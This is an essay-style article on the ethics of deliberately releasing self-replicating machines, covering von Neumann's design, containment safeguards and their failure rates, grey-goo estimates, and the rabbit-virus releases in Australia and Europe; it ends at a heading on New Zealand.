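# The ethics of deliberately releasing self-replicating machines

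## What counts as deliberately releasing a self-replicating machine?

A self-replicating machine makes working copies of itself, which can then make further copies. The broader term *replicator* also covers programs and organisms that do this, such as computer worms and bacteria. Self-replicating machines appeal to engineers because one machine could grow into a whole industry for little more than its own price, given enough material and energy. The same growth makes them dangerous, because anyone who releases replicators into the open chooses the initial number but may be unable to control how many there are a year later or where they go.

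The question of whether anyone may deliberately release a self-replicating machine mostly concerns machines that nobody has built yet, although people have already released organisms and programs that copy themselves. The question is hardest to answer when the release is meant to avert a catastrophe.

### How a machine can copy itself

A machine can build a complete copy of itself by following a description of its own parts and then putting a copy of that description into the new machine. Because the machine copies the description separately, the description doesn't have to include itself, which would require an endless series of plans within plans. The mathematician John von Neumann had worked out this solution by 1948 and presented it in *General and Logical Theory of Automata*. He imagined a reservoir of loose elementary parts, of about a dozen kinds, and a machine with three units. Unit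 A builds whatever a description specifies, and unit B copies any description it receives. Unit C has A build the machine described and B copy the description, then puts the copy into the new machine and turns that machine loose. When the whole assembly receives a description of A, B and C together, it builds a second A, B and C with their own copy of the description.

The regress never starts, because the description covers only the three units and B copies it unchanged. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of the field in the mid-twentieth century, treats this double use of the description, once as instructions and once as something to copy unread, as central to the design. Without B, a constructor that receives its own description will build another constructor, as *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) points out, but the offspring has no description and cannot reproduce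 until somebody supplies one.

Von Neumann likened the description to a gene and saw that errors in it would act like mutations, most of them fatal. But if the description also covers an extra device, F, which the machine builds alongside its copies, an error in the part about F leaves the copying intact. The mutant keeps reproducing and builds something else in place of F. So a machine released to do one job could mutate to do a different one and still copy itself.

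John von Neumann wanted his machines to mutate. He set growing crystals aside as trivial, although they also make more of themselves, because he was after machines that could pass on changes and so evolve. People who worry about safety want machines that don't mutate, but a machine that copies itself perfectly forever still counts as a replicator for the purposes of release.

### Being able to replicate, and doing it

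*Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006), from the Foresight Institute, gives a definition written with safety in mind for nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. It defines an autonomous replicator as a device that contains both enough processing and fabrication machinery to build a device like itself and enough instructions, with the means of interpreting them, to direct the work. A machine that copies itself only while it receives instructions from outside fails the second condition. A factory that makes a million identical telephones is not a replicator of any kind, because it does not build another factory.

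The definition concerns only what a device contains. A machine could meet both conditions and still sit idle in a field because it found no fuel or material. Von Neumann made a related point when he held that nobody can call an automaton good or bad, fast or slow, without specifying the surroundings in which it works. It therefore helps to distinguish the capacity to replicate, replication inside a factory, and replication in the open.

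Bacteria in a laboratory freezer can replicate but don't, while those in an industrial vat replicate using feedstock that people supply and can cut off. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, date the first manufacture of human insulin by engineered bacteria to 1982, and industry has used bacteria this way ever since. They argue that machine replicators should work in the same way. A replicator confined to a factory can make simple products that do not replicate, and only the products need to leave the factory. A medical device made this way would also be smaller and more efficient than one that had to carry its own copying machinery inside a patient.

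If they are right, most of the economic case for self-replicating machines doesn't support releasing them. A good safety record in factories would also be weak evidence that the machines are safe in the open, where nobody controls the supply of feedstock. The popular fear of "grey goo", replicators that consume living matter as raw material, concerns machines in the open, as does the Foresight rule against building anything able to replicate there.

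### Release, leak and escape

The law has had to define release for living things. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001), which is still in force in amended form, defines deliberate release as "any intentional introduction into the environment" of a genetically modified organism without specific containment measures to limit its contact with people and the environment and keep them safe. Because the release must be both intentional and uncontained, sowing a modified crop in an ordinary field counts even if nobody expects harm, but growing it in a sealed glasshouse does not.

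The Directive defines an organism as a biological entity, so it would not cover a metal machine. But its idea of deliberate release easily extends to machines. Someone deliberately releases a replicator by intentionally putting it into an environment without barriers that confine it. Safeguards inside the machine do not change this. If a designer builds in a limit on the number of generations and then scatters the machines over a desert, that is still a deliberate release, though the limit is a reason to think it might be an acceptable one.

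A leak from a laboratory is unintentional, so it isn't a deliberate release. The moral questions it raises are about care, such as whether the seals were good enough and whether anyone should have been doing the work at all. The Directive's preamble provides for penalties where a forbidden release results from negligence, so carelessness is no excuse in European law. Someone who keeps replicators behind a fence that he knows will fail is harder to classify, but is probably releasing them deliberately.

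*Escape* is the spread of released replicators beyond the intended place, time, number or task. It can therefore follow a release that was deliberate, lawful and well meant. The Directive requires the member state to terminate an unauthorised release, begin remedial action if necessary, and inform the public and the other member states. But terminating a release may be impossible if what was released can reproduce. The Directive's preamble warns that released organisms may reproduce and cross national frontiers, and that the effects may be irreversible.

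The arithmetic of copying explains much of the worry. If every machine makes one copy of itself in a time T, and none breaks down or runs short of material, then the population after a time t is

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/T)

where N0 is the number at the start. Release one machine and let it double 40 times. The formula gives 2^40, which is 1,099,511,627,776, or about 1.1 trillion machines. If T is a day, that takes less than six weeks; if T is a year, it takes four decades, and there is a good deal more time to change one's mind. Half of the trillion appear in the last doubling. An overseer who first notices trouble when the population stands at one per cent of its final size has fewer than seven doublings left in which to act. Destroying 99.9 per cent of the machines sets the survivors back by only about ten doublings.

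The formula describes the early stage of a release in which the machines replicate successfully. No real population follows it for long, because material runs out and machines wear out.

### What exists in late 2026

Leaving aside living things, no physical machine is yet known to replicate unaided from raw material.

Self-copying software dates back to 1953, when Nils Aall Barricelli ran the first experiments on a computer at Princeton, where numbers copied themselves along a strip of memory, mutated and competed. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) lists later examples, including quines, which are programs that output their own code, and Tierra, a virtual computer in which self-copying programs evolved while competing for processor time and memory. The paper explains that software replicates easily because the host computer does most of the constructing, so a program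 only needs to get existing machinery to copy it. Engineered bacteria have a similar advantage, since they inherit from nature nearly everything they need to divide.

Xenobots, small clusters of living frog cells, are the strangest case. *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues, 2021) reports that they can make copies of themselves in a dish. The team took stem cells from frog embryos and let them clump together. Over five days the clumps grew into spheres of about 3,000 cells, with beating hairs on the surface that let them swim. The team placed twelve spheres in a dish six centimetres wide, among some 60,000 loose stem cells. As the spheres moved, they pushed loose cells into piles, and a pile of at least 50 cells could develop into a new swimming sphere. In a control without any parent spheres, the loose cells formed no offspring.

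The process soon stopped. The researchers had to move the offspring to a fresh dish with fresh cells for each new round, and the line lasted one generation in four of the five trials and two in the fifth. Offspring came out smaller each time, until they were too small to swim. A computer search for a better parent shape produced a C-shaped body, which extended the process to as many as four rounds. Withholding loose cells stops the process altogether.

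This is replication of a kind, and no known plant or animal reproduces in this way. But the xenobot does little more than sweep living cells into a heap, where they stick together, grow and develop by themselves. It does not make its parts, and the cells that people put in the dish already contain the instructions for building a sphere.

Robots made of metal and plastic have a longer history but have achieved less. Decades ago, Lionel Penrose's wooden blocks and Homer Jacobson's model trains demonstrated the principle of self-replication using specially prepared pieces. The most recent attempt, *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), used identical modules, each with a battery, a small computer, two motor-driven joints and magnets at both ends. A parent robot of five modules crawled to five spare ones, picked them up one after another by magnetic contact, and separated from them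 once they had folded into a second robot of the same shape. A person steered the parent throughout and judged by eye whether each module had attached. The team reported one success with this design and one with a three-module design. Nobody has yet tested whether an offspring can make a further copy.

The robot meets neither half of the Foresight definition. It fabricates nothing, since the motors and chips arrive finished inside the modules, and a human operator directs the collecting. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge these limits and are working on autonomous control. They also note that earlier electromechanical work has stayed largely in simulation or in structured, partly scaffolded settings.

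The most ambitious plans are for the Moon. *Design Limits on Large Space Stations* (2024) describes a scheme in which a 100-tonne seed of equipment and supplies grows into a factory that can duplicate itself within a year. At that rate, one factory would become 1,024 in ten years. The scheme's designers allowed that shipping the microchips from Earth might be practical, in which case the factory would not be fully autonomous. Philip Metzger and his team have since argued that a self-replicating industry in space could start within a few decades, and Justin Lewis-Weber has proposed a small lunar seed factory that would build parts for solar power stations in orbit.

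The hardware for self-replication is far less developed than the idea. *From Early Concepts to Lunar Hypertelescopes* (2026) reports that several studies have made construction elements from imitation lunar soil, by heating it or by 3D printing. These elements are useful, but making them is a very long way from building a factory that makes its own motors. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, is much more hopeful and calls self-replication a near-term capability for humanity. He works on the problem himself and may be right, but this is a forecast, and for now there is still time to work out the ethics of releasing such machines before they can be built.

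### What is at stake

Two more terms help describe how much harm a release could do. An effect is *irreversible* if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it would take so much money, effort or time that the effect is permanent in practice. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Every existential catastrophe is irreversible, but many irreversible effects are far less serious. For example, a weed that nobody can clear from an island changes the island permanently without threatening anyone's survival. Irreversible effects can also be good, as when people eradicate a disease and hope the result will last.

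Releasing replicators might be irreversible without posing an existential risk, and it might also remove one. Three possible releases illustrate the difference. The first is the "immune system" that Jacobstein thinks people might deploy on Earth, a population of defensive replicators released in advance to stop hostile ones. In the second, people would send a few replicators to an asteroid on course for Earth, and the replicators would multiply using the asteroid's material until there were enough of them to destroy it. In the third, replicators released after an earthquake or a flood would quickly make what the survivors need. Such a disaster may kill thousands of people, but it does not threaten the species.

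## Could a released population be kept within bounds?

A released population can grow larger than intended, spread outside its intended area, remain active too long or do things outside its task. A safeguard against one of these failures may do nothing to prevent the others.

### How a population can escape

The plainest way is to go on copying. Freitas and Merkle list what a population needs if it is to keep doubling: plenty of material, energy and information, somewhere for its waste to go, room to spread, and a death rate that stays below the birth rate. Sooner or later something runs short. On the surface of a planet, for example, offspring soon hem in the machines in the middle. Only those at the edge can then go on copying, and the population grows roughly with the square of the number of generations instead of doubling. Ecologists often model the slowdown with the logistic equation,

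dN/dt = R × N × (1 − N/K)

where N is the number of replicators, R is their growth rate when nothing holds them back, and K is the largest population that the environment can support. Growth stops when N reaches K. This is not much comfort, because K depends on the environment and not on what the designer wanted. If a desert has enough material for a billion machines, growth will stop at about a billion even if the job needed a thousand.

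A population of replicators can also stay small and still spread beyond the area intended for it. Wind, water and traffic can carry small objects a long way. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, imagined a simple replicator that lives on tyre rubber and road tar, so that cars would distribute it along the road network. Dispersal can also be difficult. He mentions field tests in which engineers injected pollution-eating bacteria into the ground and had trouble getting them to move through the groundwater, because the cells stuck to iron oxides in the soil. Other sites may have different soil, so this effect can't be relied on to contain a release.

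Copying errors matter more, because selection acts on them. Suppose every machine carries a counter that stops its line after 40 generations, and one machine is built with a broken counter. After 40 generations the other machines stop copying, but this one and its descendants continue and soon outnumber the rest, even if it was one machine in a trillion. Most errors are fatal, as von Neumann expected, but machines with the few errors that disable a limit can leave the most descendants.

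Machines can also pass on faults that are not in their blueprint. Freitas and Merkle quote a warning from the nanotechnology researcher Christopher Phoenix that a badly made robot arm might build more arms with the same fault.

Someone could also capture a few of the machines, change their instructions and release them again, gaining exponential growth without having invented anything. The Foresight Institute's undated post *Self-replicating machines and risk* argues that the ability to replicate is a poor guide to this danger. It compares two imaginary factories, one that makes tiny building blocks from acetylene and assembles them into products, and one that only assembles ready-made blocks. The assembler would be much easier to design so that it could copy itself, since it does perhaps a tenth of the work. But a government that wanted to catch up in nanotechnology would gain far more from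 the block-maker, which can build the assembler, while neither factory can build a block-maker. The argument is a good one for machines that need purified feedstock from a supplier, but it is weaker for machines loose in the open, where a hijacker who takes one may soon have a million.

A population may also remain after it has done its job. In Philip K. Dick's story "Autofac" (1955), which Freitas and Merkle quote, automatic factories keep using up the planet's minerals after a war because nobody can tell them it is over. Even machines that have stopped working can stay in the air for years. Freitas calculates that particles with a radius of one micron (a thousandth of a millimetre) take about 1.3 years to fall ten kilometres through still air, and particles a tenth of that size take about 67 years.

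### The worst case in numbers

The extreme form of escape is *ecophagy*, the technical name for grey goo. The engineer Eric Drexler warned in 1986 that tough, omnivorous replicators could reduce the biosphere to dust in days. Freitas tried to estimate how fast this could happen by treating several limits separately. The resulting estimates are very different, so it matters which estimate people quote.

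He began with copying alone. From Drexler's designs for molecular manipulators he estimated that the simplest autonomous replicator would need about 70 million atoms and could copy itself in about 100 seconds. It would weigh about 1.7 × 10^-18 kilograms. The world's living matter contains enough carbon for about 1.2 × 10^15 kilograms of carbon-rich machines, so a single replicator would have to multiply its mass by about 7 × 10^32. Freitas used the formula for continuous growth:

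t = T × ln(final mass / initial mass) = 100 s × ln(7 × 10^32) ≈ 7,600 s

This is a little over two hours if every part of a half-built machine starts helping as soon as it is ready. If machines have to be complete before they start copying, the same growth takes about 109 doublings, or three hours. The estimate also assumes that the replicators are already spread evenly through the living world, and it ignores heat.

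Replicators released at a single site and drifting at 10 metres a second, roughly the average wind speed, would need about a month to cover the Earth. Starting from 10,000 evenly spaced sites would cut this to about six hours. Distance therefore gives good protection against an accident in one laboratory, but much less against a release planned to cover the world, even a well-meant one.

Freitas relied most on heat as a limit on replication. Making and breaking strong chemical bonds gives off energy, and he used Drexler's figure of about 100 megajoules for each kilogram of product. Building 1.2 × 10^15 kilograms of machines in 7,600 seconds would release about 1.2 × 10^23 joules, which is about ninety times the energy that the Earth receives from the sun in that time. The replicators' food would boil or burn long before they finished. They would have to slow down to avoid destroying it, and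 even then their waste heat would create warm patches that people could look for with infrared satellites.

Once the population reaches the highest temperature it can work at, each doubling has to take about twice as long as the one before, because twice as many machines must share the same limit on total heat output. Freitas calculated a case with a copying time of 100 seconds and a global average temperature of 300 kelvin, or 27°C. The slowdown begins when replicators amount to only 0.001 per cent of living matter, and the remaining 17 or so doublings take about seven months. A population that added only about 4°C to global warming, which he put near the threshold for immediate detection by climate measurements, would need about 20 months. The 20-month figure may be too low, because his table gives about 19 months for the final doubling alone, and by his approximation the whole heat-limited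 stage lasts about twice as long as that.

Nobody has tested any of this, since nobody has built such a machine. The copying time comes from a design on paper. The energy figure is the more important assumption, because Drexler also thought that nearly reversible chemistry might in theory reduce the energy needed to 0.1 megajoules per kilogram. The final doubling could then take 14 hours for the same 4°C of warming, leaving very little time to respond. Freitas thought such efficiency unlikely in machines that have to digest every kind of living tissue, and pointed out that living things, after eons of evolution, still use about 38 megajoules to fix a kilogram of carbon. That is a reasonable argument about early designs, but it doesn't rule out more efficient ones later.

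Other simplifications make the danger look greater than it probably is. Freitas's replicator can eat any living thing, whereas the fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes to double and can digest only a few kinds of food. He found that a shortage of sulphur could slow some designs by a factor of up to 41. Plants also grow back, and he estimated that replicators might have to remove between 0.4 and 10 per cent of all living matter every year to outpace the regrowth. He thought it highly unlikely that machines capable of this would arise purely by accident.

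Being able to detect a released population helps only if someone is watching for it and can respond, so Freitas wanted research into defences and a moratorium on foraging replicators as well as satellites. He calculated that existing instruments could pick up the warmth of a population growing on the sea floor before it had used a billionth of the carbon available there. But replicators slow enough to hide their heat could multiply unnoticed for many years unless people sampled soil, sea and air directly. The most worrying case is machines that float in the air and copy themselves from carbon dioxide and sunlight. They could in theory blot out the sun in two days, going from 1 per cent of full darkness to 100 per cent in only about 3.5 hours. Better dust monitors might give earlier warning. Freitas concluded that every scenario he examined seemed to permit early detection by "vigilant monitoring".

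### Safeguards and how they fail

Hardly anyone would defend releasing a self-replicating machine on Earth if it could consume almost anything. For a more limited machine, the question is whether its designer can build in limits that hold.

In a *broadcast architecture*, replicators lack full instructions and copy themselves only while they receive an outside signal. Freitas and Merkle compare this to a living cell, in which the nucleus sends out messages and up to ten million ribosomes, without plans of their own, build proteins from them. They call the design "inherently safe" because the constructors cannot function alone. The operator can switch off the transmitter to stop the whole population from copying, or use it to give the machines a different job. But this works only if the machines have too little memory to record the broadcast, because a machine that can store and replay the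 signal is an autonomous replicator. The transmitter is also an attractive target for a hijacker, since whoever controls it controls every machine. Attempts to block the signal may also be incomplete. Freitas and Merkle cite an experiment in which molecules designed to intercept a cell's messages for one protein reduced its production by 98 per cent.

In a *vitamin architecture*, machines can copy themselves only if people supply a "vitamin", a part or chemical that is absent from the environment. Freitas and Merkle suggest that one proposed molecular assembler might need only acetylene and a single kind of vitamin molecule. The safeguard fails if the environment contains the vitamin or a close substitute, or if a mutant can copy itself without it. It also fails if people keep supplying the vitamin when they shouldn't, perhaps because they have come to depend on what the machines make.

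Bacteria engineered to need a synthetic nutrient apply the same idea to living things, and they are unusually easy to test because a small flask holds billions of them. An experimenter puts the cells on a medium without the nutrient, counts the colonies that grow anyway, and divides by the number of cells to get the escape rate. If none of n cells escapes, the experimenter can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 3/n. Finding no escapes among 100 billion cells would therefore still be compatible with 30 escapes in a release of a trillion. The test also leaves out anything that the cells might obtain from their neighbours in real soil. In crops, Freitas and Merkle report only limited success for "terminator" technology, a form of biological containment that plant scientists developed to stop modified plants from spreading their genes to related crops nearby.

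A *replication cap* limits the number of generations. *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) models one on telomeres, the protective ends of chromosomes. In most human cells, these shorten at every division, and the cell stops dividing after about 50. Ellery's machine would keep its program in magnetic memory with a tail of blank memory cells attached. Before each round of copying, it would remove one memory cell from its own tail and then build offspring with tails of the new length. Copying stops when the tail is gone. Ellery considers physically removing a memory cell more robust than lowering a stored number.

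If each machine makes two offspring per generation, the population triples each generation because the parents remain. Starting from one machine, thirteen generations would produce a population of 3^13, or about 1.6 million. One generation too many would bring it to about 4.8 million.

A machine that makes one offspring per generation needs only its tail as a counter. To make two with tails of equal length, it needs a second counter, and if that counter sticks, the machine can go on producing offspring without shortening its tail. Ellery likens this to cancer. Between 85 and 90 per cent of human tumours have active telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds telomeres, so living cells often escape the telomere limit that the tail imitates. Ellery's final safeguard is a stored computer virus that would disable the machine's control circuits if it began a third offspring.

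An expiry date limits how long machines persist, which a cap does not, since a machine can stop copying and keep working for years. The Foresight guidelines, which Freitas and Merkle reproduce, suggest programming termination dates into devices. These must be calendar dates, because if each machine wears out after a year but copies itself first, the population can continue indefinitely, as animal populations do. A calendar date fails if a machine's clock stops or resets, so machines with stopped clocks will remain after the others have shut down.

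Encryption is meant to protect against both mutation and theft. The guidelines call for a machine to encrypt its blueprint so that any copying error turns the whole thing into nonsense. A mutant then can't build anything, so there are no working variants for selection to favor, and a thief can't easily edit the design. The physicist Freeman Dyson found this the most interesting idea in the guidelines, and wondered whether cells had evolved something similar against viruses. But the machine has to decrypt the blueprint to use it, so it must have access to the key, and encryption can't catch an error that happens after decryption. It also does nothing about Phoenix's badly made arm, because the blueprint for that arm is correct.

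Error correction repairs mistakes instead of making them fatal. In its simplest form, a machine keeps three copies of its description and uses the majority value for each bit. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at a given bit, the chance that at least two are wrong is about three in a trillion. More efficient codes give better protection with less memory. Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, note that space systems routinely achieve one wrong bit in 10^9, and they would like one in 10^15 for replicators. For a description a billion bits long, an error rate of one in 10^15 gives one faulty copy in a million. That is one or two machines in Ellery's lunar population, but a million in a population of a trillion. Ellery and Eiben accept that a growing population will diverge to some extent whatever its designers do, so they suggest further restrictions, such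 as fixing the machines' neural networks so that they cannot learn, and letting them receive messages but not send any to each other.

A kill switch lets people stop the copying from outside. Ellery and Eiben designed two for the Moon that work by withholding materials. Sodium and chlorine are scarce there, so people would send salt from Earth, and without it the machines could not make some of the magnets they need for motors. Tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium would come from central supplies at the lunar south pole, which people could also cut off. These switches depend on local geology. Ellery and Eiben point out that the salt switch would not work on Mars, and Ellery later acknowledged that neither would work for probes travelling to other stars. After the supply stopped, machines that had built up stocks could keep copying for a while, and existing machines might keep working much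 longer. Ellery and Eiben also discuss a related scheme for evolving robots in a single production centre, in which closing the centre stops reproduction but leaves the existing robots running.

### One failure in a trillion

A safeguard can be extremely reliable and still not be reliable enough. Take a cap of 40 generations, with each machine making one copy per generation. If everything works, the population stops at 2^40, or about 1.1 × 10^12 machines. Now suppose that the cap fails once in every 10^12 copyings. The expected number of failures is

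1.1 × 10^12 × 10^-12 = 1.1

and the chance of at least one is

1 − e^(−1.1) ≈ 0.67

or about 67 per cent. One failure may be enough, because the machine that has it can found a new population with no cap at all.

The simplest way to reduce the risk is to allow fewer generations. With a cap of 30, the population stops at about 1.1 billion, and the chance of a failure, at the same failure rate, is about 0.1 per cent. For Ellery's 1.6 million machines, it would be less than two in a million. Since half of the copying takes place in the last doubling, stopping one doubling earlier roughly halves the expected number of failures.

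Adding safeguards also helps, if they fail independently. Suppose a cap and a vitamin requirement each fail once in a million replications. Independent probabilities multiply, so both will fail in the same replication only once in 10^12. A third safeguard of the same quality makes that once in 10^18. Freitas and Merkle appeal to this kind of redundancy when they claim that many dozens of additional safeguards could make the probability of a malfunction arbitrarily low.

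Simply multiplying the failure probabilities is too optimistic for replicators, even when the failures are independent, because offspring inherit them. A machine whose cap has failed passes on the fault, and any of its descendants may also lose the vitamin requirement. After 40 generations, the average machine has about 20 copyings in its ancestry, and either safeguard could have failed at any of them. If machines with one fault copy as fast as the rest, the expected number of double failures is about 43, where multiplication gives 1.1. With three safeguards, the chance that some machine loses all of them is roughly one in 800, where multiplication gives one in a million. A designer could reduce the risk by making each machine test all its safeguards before it copies and stop if any has failed, although the test can fail too.

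Shared causes of failure do far more damage than independent ones. Suppose that one in every thousand events that disable a safeguard disables them all. Then all the safeguards fail together once in 10^9 copyings, however many there are, and a population of a trillion will have about 1,100 complete failures. The cause might be a burst of radiation, a mistake in a component that all the safeguards use, or a person who wants them off. In Ellery's design, an obvious candidate is the magnetic memory, which holds the program, the tail that counts generations and the emergency virus. He chose it partly because it withstands radiation well, which helps, but a safeguard outside the machine, such as the Moon's lack of salt, is still more useful than another one inside it, because a memory fault cannot remove it.

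The failure rates would also be very hard to determine. By the 3/n rule, an engineer who wants to be 95 per cent confident that a cap fails less than once in 10^12 copyings has to observe three trillion copyings without a failure, which is nearly three times as many as the release would involve. This might be possible with bacteria, but it is hopeless with machines of any appreciable size. The engineer would have to calculate the rate from a model, which would leave out any shared cause of failure that nobody had thought of.

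### Control against usefulness

Most of these safeguards stop the machines, or at least stop them from copying themselves. Freitas and Merkle illustrate the principle with the rules of BattleBots, a televised contest in which a robot must cut power to its motors and weapons within one second of losing its radio signal. That rule is obviously right for an armed robot near an audience, but much less clearly right for replicators sent to destroy an asteroid, which may lose contact with Earth whenever the asteroid's rotation puts them on its far side. After an earthquake, the transmitter may be down and the road used to deliver the vitamin may be blocked. A machine that depends on a signal or a supply may therefore fail in the emergency that justified releasing it.

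A designer can ease the problem by letting machines go on for a while without the signal, or by storing the vitamin nearby in advance, but either measure gives up some control. If a machine and its descendants may copy for 40 generations without contact, the broadcast architecture offers no more protection than a 40-generation cap while contact is lost. Backup transmitters also help, but each one gives a hijacker another way to take control.

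Ellery and Eiben faced the same conflict in considering self-replicating machines for the Moon. The strictest control they considered was to build all the replicators in central factories, which would prevent exponential growth in production capacity. They rejected this as impractical because it would remove much of the attraction of self-replication. Even their milder plan, to supply only a few materials centrally, would create bottlenecks at the supply points as the population grew.

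They are also sceptical about letting replicators learn and evolve within limits, and warn that "partial control is more dangerous than no control" because it creates an illusion. This goes too far as a general rule. A cap that works in 99 releases out of 100 is better than no cap if the release would have gone ahead anyway. But if people go ahead only because there is a cap, the cap has added to the danger, and one that fails one time in 100 may not justify a release that could do irreversible harm.

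The designer also has to set the limits before anyone knows exactly how big the job will be. If an asteroid turns out to need four million of Ellery's machines, thirteen generations will produce too few. Allowing two spare generations would solve that, but would also permit nine times as many machines as the original plan.

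## What happened when self-spreading organisms were released on purpose?

Nobody has yet released a self-replicating machine into the open, so the closest physical evidence comes from viruses and organisms that people have released because they spread by themselves. The best-documented cases are two rabbit diseases, which are a biased sample because they are well known for having spread so far. New Zealanders have introduced at least 321 species since 1874 to control pests and weeds or to disperse animal dung, and according to the Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment's *The Rabbit Calicivirus Disease (RCD) Saga* (1998), only 75 of the species brought in for biological control became established.

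### Myxoma virus in Australia

Settlers brought a small group of wild rabbits from Britain to Australia in 1859, and by 1950 there were probably hundreds of millions. Myxoma virus comes from South America, where it causes a harmless skin growth in the local forest rabbit. In European rabbits it causes myxomatosis, a disease that swells the head and eyelids and usually kills.

*Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* (Kerr, Liu and colleagues, 2015) describes how Australian scientists infected wild rabbits with myxoma virus at five sites in the Murray Valley, in the south-east, between March and November 1950. The virus spread poorly and seemed to die out, as it had in earlier trials. In December it reappeared, and by the following autumn it had crossed much of south-eastern Australia. Floods had let mosquitoes, which carry the virus from rabbit to rabbit, breed in normally dry country, and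 landholders probably helped by moving infected rabbits around. The released strain killed as many as 99.8 per cent of the rabbits it infected. Observers at the time thought tens of millions had died, though they admitted they had little basis for the figure.

These small trials were a poor guide to what a large release would do. The first field releases were in very dry country without mosquitoes, so they revealed little about wetter places, and the 1950 trial became the actual release when the virus spread from it. The same virus failed altogether in New Zealand in 1952 because, according to Te Ara's *Biological control*, nothing there could carry it from rabbit to rabbit. Whether a replicator spreads may depend on something missing from the trial site, and one that seems to have died out may spread again after rain.

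The virus soon changed. A rabbit that died quickly gave mosquitoes little time to bite it, so strains that killed more slowly spread to more rabbits. Very mild strains also spread less, because the rabbit's immune system controlled them before many mosquitoes had picked them up. Researchers tracked the change by infecting laboratory rabbits, usually five or six, with each field sample of the virus. The original strain quickly became rare, and for the next thirty years the most common strains killed between 70 and 95 per cent of laboratory rabbits.

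Wild rabbits also became more resistant to the disease. At Lake Urana in New South Wales, researchers took rabbits that had not yet caught it from each generation and infected them with a standard strain. Over seven yearly outbreaks, the death rate in these tests fell from 90 to 26 per cent.

The later strains, usually called milder, killed a smaller share of infected rabbits but made many of them ill for longer. Laboratory rabbits infected with the original strain survived for 13 days or less on average, while those infected with the most common later strains survived for 17 to 29 days, and most of them still died. If animal suffering matters, this longer illness counts against the release, although nobody could have chosen or prevented it once the virus was loose.

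The fall in the death rate didn't last either. A later study, *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia*, reports that virus samples from the 1990s gave laboratory rabbits a new form of the disease, in which the immune system collapsed, and that some killed faster than the original strain. The study explains this as an adaptation to resistant rabbits. Cooke (2024), in *Problems with Fenner and Marshall's method of estimating myxoma virus virulence*, also argues that the virus has kept pace with its hosts.

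The release worked as pest control. In the early 1990s, rabbit numbers were perhaps 5 per cent of their earlier level in Australia's farming areas and 25 per cent in the drier rangelands. But the strains then keeping numbers down differed from the one scientists had tested.

### A private release in France

Paul-Félix Armand-Delille, a retired French physician, read about the Australian results and decided to try the virus on his estate at Maillebois, west of Paris. In June 1952 he infected two wild rabbits with a strain from a laboratory collection in Lausanne. The estate covered about three square kilometres, and he believed its enclosure would keep the disease in. Within six weeks 98 per cent of his rabbits were dead, and by four months after the release somebody had found an infected carcass 50 kilometres away.

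The virus then spread through western Europe, Britain and Ireland. Some people carried it on purpose, including to Britain in 1953, while others tried hard to stop it. Kerr and colleagues report that the efforts to stop it achieved nothing, and cite estimates that wild rabbit numbers fell by 99 per cent in the United Kingdom and by 90 to 95 per cent in France. The disease also seriously harmed farms that bred rabbits for meat and fur.

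A French court convicted Armand-Delille in January 1955 and fined him 5,000 francs. In June 1956 an honorary director-general of the forestry service gave him a gold medal, with his portrait on one side and a dead rabbit on the other. Both responses are understandable, because his experiment greatly benefited farmers and foresters but did great harm to hunters and rabbit breeders. It also badly harmed the Iberian lynx, which lives mainly on rabbits and can't easily change its diet.

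Armand-Delille could not have weighed the release's overall good and harm, because he expected its effects to stop at the edge of his land. His enclosure might have held rabbits, but insects could carry the virus across it. By the definition used here, he released the virus deliberately and it then escaped, because he meant to infect only the wild rabbits on his estate.

Myxoma virus is still changing more than seventy years after its release. In Europe, a form that has acquired genetic material from another virus now infects Iberian and brown hares as well as rabbits. *Emergence of Recombinant Myxoma Virus in Algerian Farmed Rabbits*, published in 2026, reports the first evidence of this form in Algeria, from a family's small group of unvaccinated rabbits.

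### Rabbit haemorrhagic disease

Australia's second rabbit virus escaped before anyone had decided to release it. Rabbit haemorrhagic disease, which appeared in China in 1984, kills most susceptible rabbits within 24 to 60 hours. Australian scientists spent several years in a high-security laboratory testing whether the virus would infect other species. In March 1995 they began trials in quarantine pens on Wardang Island, four kilometres off the coast of South Australia.

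Schwensow, Cooke and colleagues (2014), in *Rabbit haemorrhagic disease*, reconstructed how the virus spread. It began spreading between pens on 23 September and infected a rabbit outside the quarantine area the next day. It reached the mainland on about 1 October, but nobody found a dead rabbit there until 12 October. By 22 October, and possibly as early as 12 or 13 October, it had reached two places more than 300 kilometres from the island. So the virus may already have been far inland when people learned it was on the mainland. It also reached an uninhabited island about 20 kilometres offshore.

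Rabbits could not have carried the disease so far. Blowflies probably carried it, as they feed on dead rabbits and can keep the virus alive for up to nine days. The authorities had a plan for an escape, called Operation Garter, but it failed to contain the virus (Effler, 2015, *Australia's War against Rabbits*).

The virus first escaped by accident, and an official programme then released it across Australia from 1996. Rabbit numbers fell by 60 per cent nationally, and by more in dry areas, where no other control is affordable. The escape embarrassed the institutions involved, but it reduced rabbit numbers as they had hoped the virus would, which makes it easy to forget how badly the containment failed. People would see the same failure very differently if the virus had infected sheep.

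The new virus did not become milder as myxoma virus had. Schwensow and colleagues think selection has kept it highly lethal, because flies carry it between rabbit populations so easily that the most successful strains are those that reach new rabbits first and infect them quickly. At their main study site, large annual outbreaks replaced irregular ones after 2006, although rabbits had begun to develop some resistance. An expert who had predicted the course of haemorrhagic disease from the early history of myxomatosis would have been wrong, even though the two viruses had the same host in the same country.

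The host range may also change. A related virus, RHDV2, emerged in Europe in 2010 and has since spread around the world. According to *Sustained Impact of RHDV2 on Wild Rabbit Populations across Australia*, it infects several species of hares and cottontails, and can kill very young rabbits that survive the older virus. RHDV2 did not come from the Wardang Island trial, but it shows how much a close relative can differ from a carefully tested virus.

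### New Zealand's illegal release

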